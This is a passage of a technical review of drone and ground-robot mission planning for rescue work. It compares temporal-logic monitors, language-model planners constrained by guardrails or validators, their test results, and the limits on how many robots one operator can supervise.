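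In a trial with real robots on a 16 by 14 metre model of a plant, two drones, four wheeled robots and two legged ones completed all eight tasks in ten minutes. But the trial had three operators for the eight robots, so it's little evidence that one person can run a large fleet. A motion-capture system tracked the robots, and the wireless network covered the whole site. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their system assumes continuous communication, which the Orchestrator guidance rules out. They suggest having robots meet at planned times and places to exchange data.

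### Monitoring the cabin mission

At each step, a monitor classifies each clause as permanently satisfied, permanently violated, or still open. While the drone is in the air, a prohibition such as G ¬n can only be violated or still open, and a goal such as F a can only be satisfied or still open.

The monitor in the chemical plant system tracks which states the automaton could be in after the tasks completed so far, then counts the fewest transitions from those states to an accepting state. If no path to an accepting state is left, the mission has failed. Otherwise, the operator can watch the count, which should fall towards zero.

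We can do the same for formula M. Suppose the drone can be in only one place at each step, can report from anywhere, and sees someone at cabin A but never sends the report.

| What has happened | Fewest steps to finish | Verdict on M |
|---|---|---|
| Take-off | 4 | Open |
| a with p | 3 | Open |
| a with p, b | 2 | Open |
| a with p, b, c | 1 | Open |
| a with p, b, c, h | 1 | Open |
| The flight ends | None left | Violated |

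The count falls steadily while an injured person waits. The missing report does not affect the count until the drone is home, because the drone could still send it on the way without taking an extra step. An operator watching only the count would think the mission was going well. The monitor could raise an alarm during the flight only if the formula included a deadline, such as the thirty-second limit.

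The plant's response clauses also lack deadlines. In the trial with real robots, a wheeled robot detected an injured person at 420 seconds, but no robot in its group could carry out a rescue. The system passed the job to another group, which finished putting out a fire before starting the rescue at 490 seconds. Rescues were supposed to come first, but without a deadline in the clause, no monitor could have flagged the 70-second delay as a violation.

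A monitor can report for certain that a prohibition has been broken only once the drone is already in the fire, so a useful monitor also has to warn the operator beforehand. If the drone is 60 m from the burn area and flying towards it at 10 m/s, the operator has six seconds to act, less any delay on the radio link. STL's margin gives the distance, and a program can divide it by the speed to decide when to sound an alarm or turn the drone round without waiting for the operator.

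If drone 2 loses contact, the monitor on the ground has no data to show whether it has entered the burn area, so the display should show "unknown" and the time of the last message. A monitor on board each drone can keep checking that drone's own prohibitions, but rules that involve two drones, such as the relay over the ridge, still need information from both.

### Language models with guardrails

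In other recent systems, a language model plans the mission without a formula, and ordinary software limits what it can do. Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues (2026), in *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm*, tested this on ten simulated drones, with no person involved after the first instruction. The model can call only a fixed set of commands, such as "take off" or "go to". If it declares success too soon, gets stuck or tries to stop while drones are still in the air, it receives a short prompt to check the drones' state. These prompts, called guardrails, were written in response to earlier failures.

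They gave six models four missions, with ten runs of each. Four of the models did best:

| Mission | GLM 4.7 | GPT 5.2 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover an area, with a planning tool | 100% | 20% | 60% | 70% |
| Cover an area, without the tool | 70% | 100% | 60% | 0% |
| Fly in a star formation | 50% | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| Read sensors and decide whether to irrigate | 90% | 40% | 30% | 50% |

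GPT's results with and without the planning tool aren't directly comparable, because the two rows use different tests. With the tool, every drone had to reach its position, land and switch off. Without it, where GPT's results look much better, one drone that took off and landed inside the area was enough.

Many failures came at the end of the mission. GPT often got the drones to their positions but didn't land them all, and Grok would have scored 100% in the first row if landing hadn't counted. A guardrail reminded the models to land every drone, but they could still fail to do it. A program that keeps the mission open until every drone has landed would be more reliable. The irrigation rule was to water if average humidity was at most 57% or the temperature was at least 30°C. GPT and DeepSeek collected all the readings in 90% of runs but made the right decision in only 40%. Newer models have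 since replaced these and may do better, but this rule is also easy to program without a language model.

In *UAV-SwarmAgent* (Sautenkov, Yaqoot et al., 2026), the software does more of the work. The operator types one sentence, such as a request to check some houses because one might be on fire. A model picks points to inspect on an old aerial map and shows them to the operator. A fixed program then divides the route among the drones, and a small model on each drone looks for the incident. In an earlier prototype, the language model wrote the routing code itself, and one model rescaled the coordinates without warning, which shifted every route.

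The swarm found the incident in 244 of 255 simulated missions, or 95.7%. In five of the eleven failures, the model had chosen no point near the incident. In the other six, a drone flew over the incident without reporting it. A mission counted as a success if at least one reported picture showed the incident, however many others didn't. The median mission produced 37 pictures, and in the house-fire missions about a third of the reported pictures typically showed no fire. At five seconds each, checking 37 pictures takes about three minutes. Every map contained an incident, so the tests didn't measure how many false alarms an operator would get when there was none.

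Extra drones reduced flight time only modestly, because every drone has to fly out and back however they share the houses. Flight time with N drones was about 332 + 174/N seconds, which gives 506 seconds for one drone, 419 for two and 367 for five.

*Air-Ground Collaboration for Language-Specified Missions in Unknown Environments* (Cladera, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on communication. A drone maps an area, then searches for the ground robot near its last known position and sends it the map when the two are within range. The drone can also carry messages for the operator. A language model on the ground robot's side plans the mission, and a validator rejects any step that the map shows to be impossible and returns the reason to the model. If the robot later finds a road blocked, it deletes that road from the map and plans again.

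The pair completed five of six missions to investigate a simulated chemical spill, while a ground robot without a map completed none of three. In separate outdoor tests, the ground robot succeeded in 9 of 11 missions. Once, the user told it to inspect a black car at the end of a driveway, and it found the car even though the car was at the beginning. One mission failed when the robot lost the connection to its language model and could no longer plan. Part-way through another mission, the user told the robot to return to the start with its data, and it did.

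| System | What constrains the plan | Where tested | People tested as operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Automaton, solver, operator's corrections | Simulation and a small indoor site | 18 volunteers |
| Iannoli and colleagues | Fixed commands and guardrails | 240 simulated runs | None |
| Sautenkov and colleagues | Fixed routing program, points shown before launch | 255 simulated missions | None |
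| Cladera and colleagues | Validator that checks steps against the map | Outdoors | No measures of operators reported |

These tests can't be used to rank the systems, because the missions and the definitions of success differ. But the two systems that left the most to the software had the fewest ways for a language model to spoil a plan, and neither relies on the model to follow a rule it could break.

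### How much one person can supervise

The number of robots one person can handle depends on how long each robot can operate unattended and how long it then needs attention. Sautenkov and colleagues take this limit from earlier research. If a drone can fly alone for 100 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, the operator can look after five others in the meantime, or six in all. This assumes that the drones need attention at different times. If three find someone at once, two have to wait. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that performance can suffer with more than about three robots.

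Better automation can let a robot work alone for longer, and better commands can reduce how much of the operator's time it needs. Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, proposed commands modelled on a sports team's playbook. The operator calls a named play, and the machines fill in the details using a task model they share with the operator. An operator with more time or stronger views can specify parts of the play. They described a prototype for planning unmanned aircraft missions.

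For the volunteer, a play called "cabin round" could stand for a tested formula with blanks for the cabins, the forbidden area and the reporting deadline. The play would be a specification pattern for a whole mission. The volunteer could call it in seconds, and everyone on the team would know what to expect. But any mistake in the formula would recur in every mission that used it, and a volunteer in a hurry may not notice that the default deadline is too long.

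The 18 volunteers in the swarm study, 15 of them without relevant expertise, planned missions both by hand and with the system. With the system, non-specialists' planning time fell from 101 to 48 seconds, and the quality of plans, scored against experts' plans, rose from 7.9 to 9.0. Workload reported on a standard questionnaire was 49% lower. The abstract presents that 49% as a drop in physiological stress, but the measures based on heart rate and skin conductance fell by only about 11%.

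Some of the gain over manual planning may come from practice. Success with the system rose from 59.4% to 87.6% as training time increased, so if people planned by hand first, they would have done better the second time anyway. The comparison also can't separate the effect of temporal logic from the effects of the language model and the interface.

It's also unclear how much attention the system needs from its operator. Chen and colleagues describe the operator's involvement as sparse, but the 11-minute simulation involved 140 operations on the interface, one every 4.7 seconds. In the trial with real robots, each operator stepped in 16 times in ten minutes, about once every 37 seconds. The reported fall in average interactions from 3.49 to 0.79 is presumably per job, since 140 operations for 155 jobs is about 0.9 each.

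The operator's checks were worth the roughly 13 seconds they added to planning. Without them, plan quality fell from 9.8 to 5.9 and the number of finished tasks from 97.6 to 57.4. Non-specialists, who most need such a system, intervened 0.3 times on average, compared with 1.1 for specialists, and their plans scored 9.0 compared with 9.8. This is weak evidence because there were only three specialists, but it fits the capture-the-flag study, where people tended to approve what they were shown. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to unfamiliarity with the work, so a rescue volunteer who knows the hills might question a plan that these non-specialists approved.
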